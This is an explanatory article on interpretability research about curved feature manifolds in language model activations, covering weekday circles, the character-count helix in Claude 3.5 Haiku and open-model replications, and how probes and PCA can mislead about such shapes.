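# Finding curved feature manifolds in neural network activations and testing whether the model uses them

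## What a curved feature is, and what it means for a model to use one

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer in a stack reads this list and adds to it. Researchers call the list the residual stream, and its contents for one token at one layer an activation. Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 3,584 numbers, which can be read as the coordinates of a point in a 3,584-dimensional space.

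Much of the research on the internals of these models starts from the idea that a feature of the text corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, an activation that reaches far along the direction for French belongs to a token in French text. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this idea, an activation is a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature on the current input. Adding multiples of a few directions produces the points of a flat subspace, such as a line through the origin for one direction or a plane for two.

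A model's activations for some quantities, such as the day of the week or the number of characters so far in a line of text, follow a curve through several dimensions as the value changes, rather than a straight line. Researchers call this curve (or surface, for a quantity with more than one coordinate) a feature manifold, and each point on it represents one value. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this formally as a continuous, invertible map from values to directions, which means that neighbouring values have neighbouring directions and no two values share one. A plot can show the curve but not whether the model uses it to compute an answer, which is much harder to establish.

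### A circle of seven weekdays

A circle can represent the days of the week. If the days are numbered from Monday (0) to Sunday (6), day α sits at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78), so Monday is equally close to both. On a straight line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this formula to look for weekdays in two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found the days arranged in order around a loop.

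A single number, the angle, specifies where a day lies on the circle, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. Its embedding dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it, is two because the circle lies in a plane. Both are far smaller than the thousands of dimensions in the full activation space.

Any curve lies inside some flat subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space, and this has caused confusion about what "linear" means. After an early version of their weekday work started an argument about whether its circles were "nonlinear", Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the first. Their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace,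 but that subspace has more than one dimension, so they are not linear in the narrower, one-dimensional sense used in the paper's title.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah accepted that earlier definitions of linear representation had conflated additivity with one-dimensionality, and he argued that additivity matters more. On his account, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling. A curved feature can meet both conditions. Each point on the weekday circle defines a ray from the origin. Moving outward along Tuesday's ray gives a stronger "Tuesday", and only a change of angle gives a different day. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 look much like this. Their direction of greatest variation was intensity, which makes the full shape closer to a cone than to a ring.

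Engels and colleagues give a criterion for whether two coordinates form one feature or two. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might split in the first way, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, might split in the second. The weekday circle cannot be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no rotation of the axes makes them independent. Olah suggested continuity as a further sign that the circle is a single feature. If "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle looks more like one continuous object than seven separate labels. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation toward the following day,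 and "very early" moved it toward the day before.

### Why a good probe leaves the shape open

The most common way to look for a quantity in activations is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts the quantity from them. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are fitted. It is usually scored by R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect.

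Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters have passed since the last line break. The centroids (the average activation for each count) lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

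A linear probe can recover a feature perfectly even when the model represents it along a curve. For example, the points (cos t, sin t, ct) form a helix that climbs around a vertical axis. No straight line passes through them all, but a probe that reads only height recovers t exactly. This happens because a linear probe measures the curve's projection onto one line, so any curve that climbs steadily along that line will score well, whatever it does in other directions. A linear probe can also score poorly on a feature that is perfectly represented. If the weekdays lie on an exact circle and are numbered 0 to 6, the best linear probe for those numbers has an R² of only about 0.66, although the position on the circle identifies every day without error.

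Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They got further with dictionary features. A sparse autoencoder, or a related network, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with the strength at which it fires, is a dictionary feature. Ten of these features responded to overlapping stretches of the line, from its start to its end. This pattern, in which many features each cover a short piece of one manifold, is called tiling, and it hinted at an underlying curve.

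A second problem with good probes is that the direction that best decodes a value may not be the one the model uses. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a very small attention model to report the largest number seen so far in a sequence. A probe decoded the numbers with an R² of 0.981, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that governs the model's comparisons, an angle of about 78 degrees.

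### Why a model might bend a quantity

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve could serve a model better than a line, one of which is that a curve can keep neighbouring values distinct without large activations. To place a line break correctly, the model must distinguish 41 characters from 42, so neighbouring counts must be at least some distance δ apart to stand out from noise. If 150 counts are spaced δ apart on a ray from the origin, the largest activation has a length of about 150δ, and transformers handle such a wide range of lengths badly. They also contain normalisation steps that rescale each activation to a standard length. After that, activations differ only in direction, and the directions of points on a straight line span at most half a turn. On a circle, 150 points with the same spacing need a radius of only 24δ, and all the activations have the same length. A curve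 that winds through more dimensions can fit them within a still smaller radius.

The other reason to represent a number on a curve is that the model can then rotate it. Between nonlinear steps, a transformer's layers apply linear maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix of learned weights. Suppose the model must detect that the current count i is a few characters short of the line width k. If each is stored as a single number, a linear map can only rescale it. An attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) naturally compares two vectors by their dot product, which here is just i times k. This product grows with either number and has no peak at the edge of the line. Now place the count at angle iφ and the width at angle kφ on a circle, with φ small enough that the values do not wrap around. A matrix can rotate the count forward by ε steps, and the dot product becomes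 cos((k − i − ε)φ), which is largest exactly when ε characters remain, for any line width.

These arguments explain why a curved representation would be useful, but they do not establish that a given curve in a model exists for that purpose. It may simply reflect patterns in the training text. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that nearby months appear in similar contexts in ordinary text, and that training to predict text leads a model to reproduce the cycle. A circle of months could therefore be present whether or not any later layer uses its circular shape.

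### Five claims of increasing strength

"The model uses the curve" can mean five different things, which require very different experiments to test.

1. A probe can read the value from the activations. Testing this takes a probe fitted on some inputs and scored on others.
2. The centroids lie on a curve. Here one averages the activations for each value and examines how the averages are arranged, usually through principal components, the orthogonal directions along which a set of points varies most. The model itself runs undisturbed.
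3. The subspace that holds the curve affects the output. This needs an intervention. In ablation the researcher removes that part of the activation, by setting it to zero or to its average. In patching the researcher replaces it with a different one. A random subspace of equal size serves as the control.
4. A point placed on the curve acts as its value. Writing the Thursday point into a prompt about Monday should produce the answers that fit Thursday, and points between centroids should behave sensibly too.
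5. Later computation depends on the shape. The evidence has to reach the mechanism, either through weights that demonstrably rotate or otherwise transform the curve, or through interventions that spoil the shape, keep the values distinct, and make the operation fail.

The claims are ordered by how much each test demands, but a later claim can hold without the earlier ones, as research on probing shows. Probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and it found many kinds of information in activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces doubts about the method from a 2019 critique by Hewitt and Liang to the "amnesic probing" of Elazar and colleagues in 2021, who removed the information a probe had identified and found that the probe's accuracy did not necessarily match how much the task depended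 on that information. Later work found mismatches in both directions. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes read the count very well from some final-layer tokens, even though patching those tokens doesn't change the answer. It also reports that patching tokens in the middle layers flips the answer, although probes recover little from them.

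A natural way to test whether a point on the curve acts as its value is to compare two ways of moving an activation from one centroid to another: linear steering, which follows a straight line, and manifold steering, which follows the fitted curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared their effects on the model's output probabilities. They measured both against the behavior manifold, the curve that those probabilities trace when the quantity varies without intervention. If points on the fitted curve do act as their values, manifold steering should keep the probabilities close to the behavior manifold, while linear steering may well move them off it.

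Even success there does not settle whether later computation depends on the shape. Engels and colleagues could change a model's answers by overwriting its position on the weekday circle, but they left open whether models ever use a representation in a way that requires it to be nonlinear. The obvious guess was that a model adds three days to Friday by turning the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B and found otherwise. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 into February in later layers. So the circle can tell the model which month the question names while the arithmetic takes place elsewhere. (The sums have circles of their own, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which have nothing to do with the calendar.)

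Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents numbers on a curve, yet patching along a single straight direction is enough to change which of two numbers it picks as larger. The comparison can therefore rely on one dimension of the curved representation. The experiments do not show that the model would fail without that direction, and they cover only quantities with a natural order.

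How much a model depends on the shape may vary between operations. In the running-maximum model, Hindupur and colleagues split each number's activation into the part along the main direction and the remainder, then replaced each part separately with the corresponding part from a larger number. Replacing the part along the main direction changed how long the model kept selecting the original number at 40% of the positions where it should have, and changed which number it reported at under 1%. Replacing the remainder changed the reported number at 92% of positions and the selection at under 3%. They contrast a "crystal-like" view, in which a manifold works only as a whole, with a "clay-like" view, in which different operations use different parts of it. The running-maximum model is a minimal one built for the purpose, and it is not known how often full-sized language models split operations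 this way.

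## Averaging activations by value and viewing them in principal components

A researcher can test the second of those claims, that a quantity's centroids lie on a curve, with only recorded activations and some linear algebra.

### The procedure

1. Build inputs in which the quantity varies and everything else stays balanced. Each value should occur with the same mix of words, topics and positions, because anything that varies along with the quantity will end up in the averages too.
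2. Run the model on these inputs, choose a layer, and record the activation hᵢ at each token i along with the value of the quantity there.
3. Average by value. The centroid for value v is μᵥ = (1/nᵥ) Σ hᵢ, where the sum runs over the nᵥ tokens that have that value.
4. Centre the averages. Subtract their overall mean, μ̄ = (1/V) Σ μᵥ, where V is the number of values, and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix M.
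5. Run PCA on M. The components p₁, p₂, … are the eigenvectors of MᵀM, in descending order of their eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and component j explains a share λⱼ / Σλ of the variance among the centroids.
6. Choose how many components to keep. Common rules are to stop at a fixed share of the variance, such as 90% or 95%, or at the point where further components add little.
7. Project. The coordinates of any activation h are pⱼ · (h − μ̄), one for each component kept. Plot the centroids two or three coordinates at a time, coloured by value.

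The number of components needed is an estimate of the embedding dimension, not the intrinsic dimension. V centroids never need more than V − 1 components, so seven weekdays fit into six dimensions however the model represents them. Finding that a few components suffice is therefore far more informative for 150 values than for seven.

### Why PCA on raw activations often misses the curve

PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, whatever causes it. Activations also vary with the current word, the topic and the grammar, so the quantity under study may account for only a small part of the total variance. Along any direction, the variance of the raw activations is the variance between centroids plus the spread of individual tokens around their own centroid. PCA on raw activations ranks directions by this sum. Averaging n independent tokens for each value divides the contribution of the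 spread by n, which leaves mostly the variance between centroids.

Suppose the character count contributes a variance of 1 along one direction and the topic contributes a variance of 50 along another. In PCA on the raw activations, the first principal component is the topic direction. If we average the activations over 1,000 independent tokens for each count, the topic contributes only about 0.05 to the variance of the averages, so the first component is the count direction.

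PCA on raw activations can miss a signal that a linear probe detects. *Fresh in memory* (2025) looked for traces of the order in which a model had learned two sets of data. A linear probe could tell the two sets apart, but they overlapped completely on the first two principal components of the raw activations, and the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which tracked a model through the rounds of repeated games, averaged activations before running PCA for this reason.

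Components that describe the averages well may describe raw activations poorly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed an average activation for each of several hundred roles that a model can play. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among those averages, depending on the model. The same components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from real chats. When a paper reports that a few components hold 95% of the variance, that figure usually refers to the variance among the averages.

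### The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed every line break, and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, breaking only at word boundaries. For each token, the quantity is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own.

Rewrapping a text at a different line width changes the character count at a given word without changing the word. When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters long. "Fathers" doesn't fit, so it opens the second line and ends at a count of 7. At a width of 50, it stays on the first line and ends at a count of 42. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

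They then averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, out of a possible 149. In the first three components the averages look like a helix, and in the next three they follow a more complicated twist. (The curve also ripples, as tends to happen when many distinct points share a few dimensions.)

As a cross-check, they trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count. Each probe has a weight vector wᵥ and gives an activation h the score wᵥ · h, and a softmax turns the 150 scores into probabilities. After layer 1, the probes had a root-mean-square error of about 5 characters. The first six principal components of the 150 weight vectors held 82% of their variance. The probes learn from individual tokens, so their weights depend on the spread that averaging removes. This approximate agreement makes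 it less likely that the six-dimensional shape is a by-product of averaging.

The error of 5 characters also means that counts of 41 and 42 cannot be reliably distinguished from a single activation after layer 1, even though their centroids are separate points on the curve. Probes trained after each of the first four layers respond to progressively narrower ranges of counts, and the curve bends more sharply from layer to layer. A plot from one layer therefore shows the curve's shape only at that layer.

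### Choosing the quantity to average by

Step 2 assumes that the researcher already knows which quantity to label, but Gurnee and colleagues did not know this at the start. Early on, they tried using only probing and patching, partly to test whether dictionary features were worth using. This failed partly because their probes were one-dimensional, but also because they had not realised that the current count and the total line width were separate quantities, so some probes targeted a mixture of the two. They also had not expected the model to represent the line width only on the line-break tokens.

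Dictionary features eventually led the researchers to the right quantities. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the examples that activated them did not make the differences clear. The researchers saw the differences only when they measured the features on synthetic text, where they knew the count and the width at every token.

Averaging activations by the wrong label can also give a smooth curve. Tokens average about four characters, so the number of tokens since the last line break is closely correlated with the number of characters. If the model tracked only characters, averaging by token number would probably still give a smooth curve. To decide between two such labels, a researcher needs inputs where the usual ratio between them doesn't hold, such as lines of unusually short or long words.

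### What averaging discards

Averaging hides the spread of individual tokens. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that three components explain 96.8% of the variance among the centroids for counts 1 to 150 at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. They also fitted an idealised helix to individual tokens with counts from 20 to 150, and it captured 69% of the variance. The rest is scatter around the curve, plus any mismatch between the ideal helix and the real one.

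Averaging can produce a curve on which no token lies. Bassi and Tomar (2026) warn in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* that centroids can be well organised even when the tokens for each value form several separate clusters. Suppose a model marked each token only as early, middle or late in its line, with a tight cluster of activations for each label and some errors near the boundaries. As the character count rose, the share of tokens in each cluster would change gradually, so the centroids would trace a smooth bend from the early cluster towards the middle one and on to the late one. The plot would suggest that the model represented a continuous quantity when it had only three labels. Plotting individual tokens in the same coordinates would reveal the clusters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the probes' error of about 5 characters rules out a representation this coarse.

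The centroid for a value also reflects any other variable that changes with that value. In the rewrapped text, a count of 10 occurs at every width, but a count of 140 occurs only in lines wrapped at 140, 145 or 150. The centroid for 140 therefore reflects wide text and closeness to the end of the line as well as the count. This matters because the model's representation of the count depends on width. Gurnee and colleagues found three dictionary features active at counts of roughly 20 to 45. One responded at all widths, another mostly in wide text, and another mostly near the end of the line. Averaging separately for each combination of count and width would separate these cases, but each average would include fewer tokens.

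### Looking for the same curve in open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers have looked for the curve in other models. *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), a draft posted in January, has a plot for Llama-3.1-8B but only placeholder text where its findings should be. Sinii and Balagansky, both of T-Tech, released the finished study, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), in February. They line-wrapped 1,000 web documents, then averaged activations by character count and ran PCA on the averages for each of seven models.

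| Model | Layer | R² of linear probe | Centroid variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Models with high probe scores show smooth, ordered curves, which are usually cleanest in the first three components. GPT-2, the weakest, has a less coherent curve. GPT-2 models of all sizes also predict line breaks poorly, getting between 12.3% and 19.7% right, compared with 77.9% for Gemma-2-9B.

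The columns measure different things, so a model can score high on one and low on another. Gemma-3-4B has the highest share of centroid variance in three components but the second-lowest probe score, so three components can capture most of the variation between averages even when the count is hard to read linearly from a single token. Probe scores don't closely match behaviour either. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher probe score than Pythia-410m but predicts only 36.1% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410m.

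Sinii and Balagansky departed from the original method in several ways, including how they chose the layer to study. In each model they used the layer where a linear probe scored best, which was never one of the first two, whereas Gurnee and colleagues worked at the very start of the network. This rule could miss a layer that represents the count just as precisely but in a more strongly curved form.

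In a more serious departure, they wrapped all their text at a single width of 150 characters. The characters so far and the characters remaining therefore add up to 150, so every average by count is also an average by distance from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found separate representations of these two quantities in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open-model curves could reflect either or both.

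The fixed width also affects how to interpret the curve's period. The T-Tech researchers measured the angle of each centroid in the plane of the first two components and fitted a constant rate of turning. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which they note is close to the line length. They report that the curve turns anticlockwise in some models and clockwise in others, but this difference has no meaning because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one axis reverses the direction.

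Todd and colleagues found almost the same curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe was also at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86, and the first two components of the centroids made one turn in 154.77 characters while the third climbed almost steadily. They too fitted their probes on text wrapped at 150. But they also tested longer lines, and when they extended the counts to 300, the share of token variance that the ideal helix captured fell from 69% to 18%. They attribute the fall to the absence of a second turn within those three dimensions. A representation with a true period of 155 would have gone round again, so the figure seems to describe the range of counts sampled and not a cycle in the model. (The three dimensions came from probes fitted only up to 150, so the curve might continue to turn in other dimensions.)

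Sinii and Balagansky made no interventions. Todd and colleagues did, and removing the top three components made the model's line breaks much less accurate.

A related curve appears in a larger model on a different task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with several random strings of equal length, between 5 and 49 characters. The model uses the length of the earlier strings to predict where the next one will end. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens. In the heads that track the remaining length, the keys encode the length of a finished string and the queries encode the position in the current one. Plotted in principal components, the keys and queries lie on two similar curves, aligned so that the key for a given length is most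 similar to the query at the same position.

Dunefsky and colleagues describe this as the same geometric structure as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This result supports the idea that models reuse the structure, but it does not replicate the character-count curve, because the quantities differ and the vectors come from inside attention heads.

### Four ordinal tasks in Gemma and Qwen

Gurnee and colleagues also found counting curves for the row and column numbers of tables. In a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bassi and Tomar tested more widely whether ordered quantities produce such curves. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, row and column positions in tables, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text (0 for 1 to 9, 1 for 10 to 99, and so on).

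| Quantity | Values | Probe score on held-out data | Components for 90% of centroid variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–99.6% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column produce clean one-dimensional manifolds like the one for character counts. They suggest that this happens when the current token alone determines the value, and that quantities that depend on distant tokens or on meaning produce higher-dimensional or less orderly shapes.

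The number of components is weak evidence for this conclusion. If one component holds over 90% of the variance, the centroids lie close to a straight line. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six components to capture 95% of the variance, so it would count as high-dimensional by this standard, although its intrinsic dimension is one. Indentation needs two or three components and could just as well be a curve. The explanation also fits the character count poorly, because the count depends on every token since the last line break and still produces an orderly curve.

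Bracket depth is weak evidence for another reason. In Gemma-2-2B at layer 8, the centroid for depth 0 points in a different direction from the others, and the centroids for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A single distant point can put most of the variance into the first component, whether or not the remaining points are in order. The probes for bracket depth also classified at least 99% of their training examples correctly but only 53–57% of new ones. Chance would give 9%, but Bassi and Tomar suspect the probes partly learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth. An outlier could also explain part of the result for Qwen3-4B, where the first component's share of the variance for indentation and table rows jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers.

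The centroids for order of magnitude did not form a clean curve. They needed four or five principal components and showed no clear order when plotted. In the Gemma models, between 6 and 12 of the 20 dictionary features that varied most with magnitude responded sharply to particular values, but none rose or fell steadily with magnitude.

The inputs may be partly responsible, because numbers of different sizes occur in different contexts in web text. Years, for instance, nearly all have four digits, so the average for four-digit numbers will reflect dates and history as well as size. Hindupur and colleagues, who put numbers into a fixed sentence and looked at their exact values, did see a curve in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two studies differ in model, label and text, so we can't tell which difference matters.

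Bassi and Tomar also tested how concentrated the information is. They replaced a token's coordinates in the top three components with those of a token that had a different value, and reran the probe. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell from 93% to 43%, while replacing the coordinates in three random directions made almost no difference. They point out that this shows where a probe can find the information, not whether the model's output depends on it. A large fall is also almost guaranteed, because the components are by construction the directions in which the averages for different values differ most.

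Gurnee and colleagues had found attention heads that "twist" the character-count curve to line it up with the curve for line width. To look for something similar, Bassi and Tomar's last set of measurements multiplied each centroid by a head's query matrix and compared the distances between all pairs of centroids before and after. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is high when a head greatly changes the relative distances. Their ordinality score is the absolute value of the rank correlation between the values and the centroids' positions along the first principal component after the multiplication.

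For bracket depth, no head in any model had a twist score above 0.131. For indentation, the highest score was 0.803 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.214 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.331 in the larger one. For order of magnitude, Qwen3-4B's highest score was 0.724, compared with 0.210 and 0.288. Bassi and Tomar describe twisting in Qwen3-4B as 4 to 10 times stronger, but its highest scores for these last two features are only 2.4 to 3.8 times those of the Gemma models.

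The strongly twisting heads in Qwen3-4B kept indentation levels roughly in order (ordinality scores of at least 0.77) but not orders of magnitude (at most 0.23). Bassi and Tomar take this as a sign that the indentation heads perform a structured computation. But with only six indentation levels, a random ordering would score 0.77 or more about one time in ten, so a single head's score near 0.77 is weak evidence of such a computation.

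The twist score also cannot detect a pure rotation, because rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so scores zero. Gurnee and colleagues describe the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku as performing a rotation. The low-scoring heads in the Gemma models could therefore still rotate a curve in this way. A high score shows that a head distorts the curve, which is a different operation from rotating it.

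## When principal components draw a curve that means little

PCA turns almost any set of smoothly ordered points into arches, circles or waves. If activations are more alike for neighbouring values than for distant ones, that alone is usually enough for the centroids to form a tidy curve in the first few components. Geneticists and neuroscientists ran into this problem before language model researchers did.

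### Why ordered values produce waves

A PCA plot of centroids depends only on how similar the centroids are to one another, as measured by the V × V matrix G of dot products between centred centroids, Gᵢⱼ = (μᵢ − μ̄) · (μⱼ − μ̄). The centroids' coordinates on the k-th principal component are √λₖ uₖ, where uₖ is the k-th eigenvector of G and λₖ is its eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G determine the shape of any curve in the plot.

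Suppose the values form a cycle and the similarity of two values depends only on the distance between them, so that Gᵢⱼ = c(i − j) with c(d) = c(−d). Each row of G is then the row above shifted by one place, and mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiply it by a cosine wave that completes k cycles over the V values:

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(2πkj/V) = [Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/V)] · cos(2πki/V)

We can check this by substituting j = i − d and expanding the cosine. The sine terms cancel because c is the same for d and −d. This leaves the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The matching sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. When similarity falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two components are then one cosine and one sine, which together draw a circle.

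Principal components can draw a curve even when neighboring items are only slightly similar. Suppose a model gives each weekday its own direction, with all vectors of length 1 and at right angles, except that adjacent days have a cosine similarity of 0.1. Adjacent days are then 1.34 apart and all other pairs are 1.41 apart, so these are close to seven unrelated labels. The first two principal components still show a perfect heptagon in calendar order. They hold 39% of the variance, whereas any two would hold 33% if the days were entirely unrelated.

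A quantity with two ends, such as a character count, gives a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along each diagonal but does not wrap around. Its eigenvectors are still close to waves, but the slowest makes only half a cycle. With t running from 0 to 1 along the sequence, the first component is roughly cos(πt) and the second is roughly cos(2πt), which equals 2cos²(πt) − 1. Plotting the second component against the first therefore gives roughly a parabola, the "arch" or "horseshoe" seen in data from many fields. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped cubic.

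### A random walk draws the same picture

A random walk starts at the origin and adds a random vector at each step. In a space of thousands of dimensions, these steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. Distance therefore depends only on the gap, as in the derivation above.

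Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the k-th principal component of a long random walk follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the number of steps. This component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. They report that the first two together hold about 80%, though their formula gives 76%, and that the first twelve hold about 95%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, provided the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

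Researchers often visualise training by running PCA on a network's weights over time and plotting the path. They found that two components held most of the variance, which seemed to reveal something about training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, however, found that the variances for a linear image classifier and for ResNet-50, a large image model, resembled those of a random walk with drift.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components hold 95% of the variance among the character-count centroids. The formula gives 91% for six components of a random walk and 83% for three. With three components, Sinii and Balagansky measured 78.8% in GPT-2, which is below the random-walk figure, and 97.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is well above it. Even 97% would not be decisive, because a path that is smoother than a random walk, or that drifts steadily, has even more of its variance in the first components.

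In population genetics, researchers once interpreted waves in maps of the principal components of human genetic variation as traces of ancient migrations, but similar waves appear when genetic similarity simply declines with geographical distance. In neuroscience, Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from data without oscillations when the signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, point out that very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components. They add that more elaborate methods can also mislead. For example, jPCA, a variant of PCA that neuroscientists designed to find rotations, can find them in data that has none.

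*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how small time shifts can produce an extra principal component. If every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), one dimension describes the whole population. If neuron i instead responds slightly early or late, by τᵢ, its signal is approximately z(t) + τᵢz′(t). PCA then finds a second component shaped like the derivative z′, although the neurons carry no second signal.

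Tiling has a similar effect in language models. Suppose the detectors that tile the character counts have equally wide and evenly spaced ranges. The similarity of two counts is then the overlap between the sets of detectors that fire for them. Except near the ends, this overlap depends only on the distance between the counts, which is enough to produce waves in the principal components. A family of tiling dictionary features and a rippled curve in PCA are therefore partly the same finding, and each supports the other less than it may seem to.

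*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used PCA to follow how small transformers change during training. The paper warns that PCA itself can produce turning points in the resulting plots, and treats one trend as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the models' loss on unfamiliar inputs, showed it too.

### Why the ripples might be real

Gurnee and colleagues start from the same eigenvectors but reach a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that a rippled curve is the best way to fit many distinguishable values into few dimensions, so a model that has to save space should learn one.

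Their construction places 150 unit vectors around a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and at right angles to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions. The matrix of similarities is circulant, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines around the circle. The five-dimensional version with the least squared error in the similarities keeps only the eigenvectors with the five largest eigenvalues. These are a constant, a cosine and sine that complete one cycle around the circle, and another pair at twice that frequency.

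Discarding the fast waves makes the curve ripple when it is drawn in three dimensions. If the original peak of similarity is very narrow, the five eigenvalues are almost equal, and two vectors separated by an angle θ around the circle have a cosine similarity of about (1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5. The similarity is 1 for a vector with itself, falls to zero at 30 places away, reaches −0.25 at about 44 places, and rises again to 0.2 on the far side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound ringing, after the oscillation that appears when a filter removes the high frequencies from a sharp signal.

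They also got ripples in a simulation that used no eigenvectors. In it, 100 points move on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point is attracted to its six nearest neighbours in the sequence on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settle into a rippled loop, and their similarities show two rings. A narrower zone of attraction or a larger number of dimensions bends the loop more. In three dimensions the loop looks like the seam of a baseball, a shape that also appears in other researchers' plots of colours, dates and years.

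Both accounts predict the same plot, but they differ on whether the activations themselves contain ripples. When a random walk looks like a wave, the researcher has removed the fast components by plotting only the first few, and the walk itself has no ripples. In a packed representation, training left the model only a few dimensions for the quantity, so the fast components were never there and the ripples are part of the activations that later layers take as input.

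Gurnee and colleagues also checked how well pure waves describe the character-count curve. Fourier components explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible. This supports their construction, but it can't rule out the artefact, because the principal components of a random walk are also waves.

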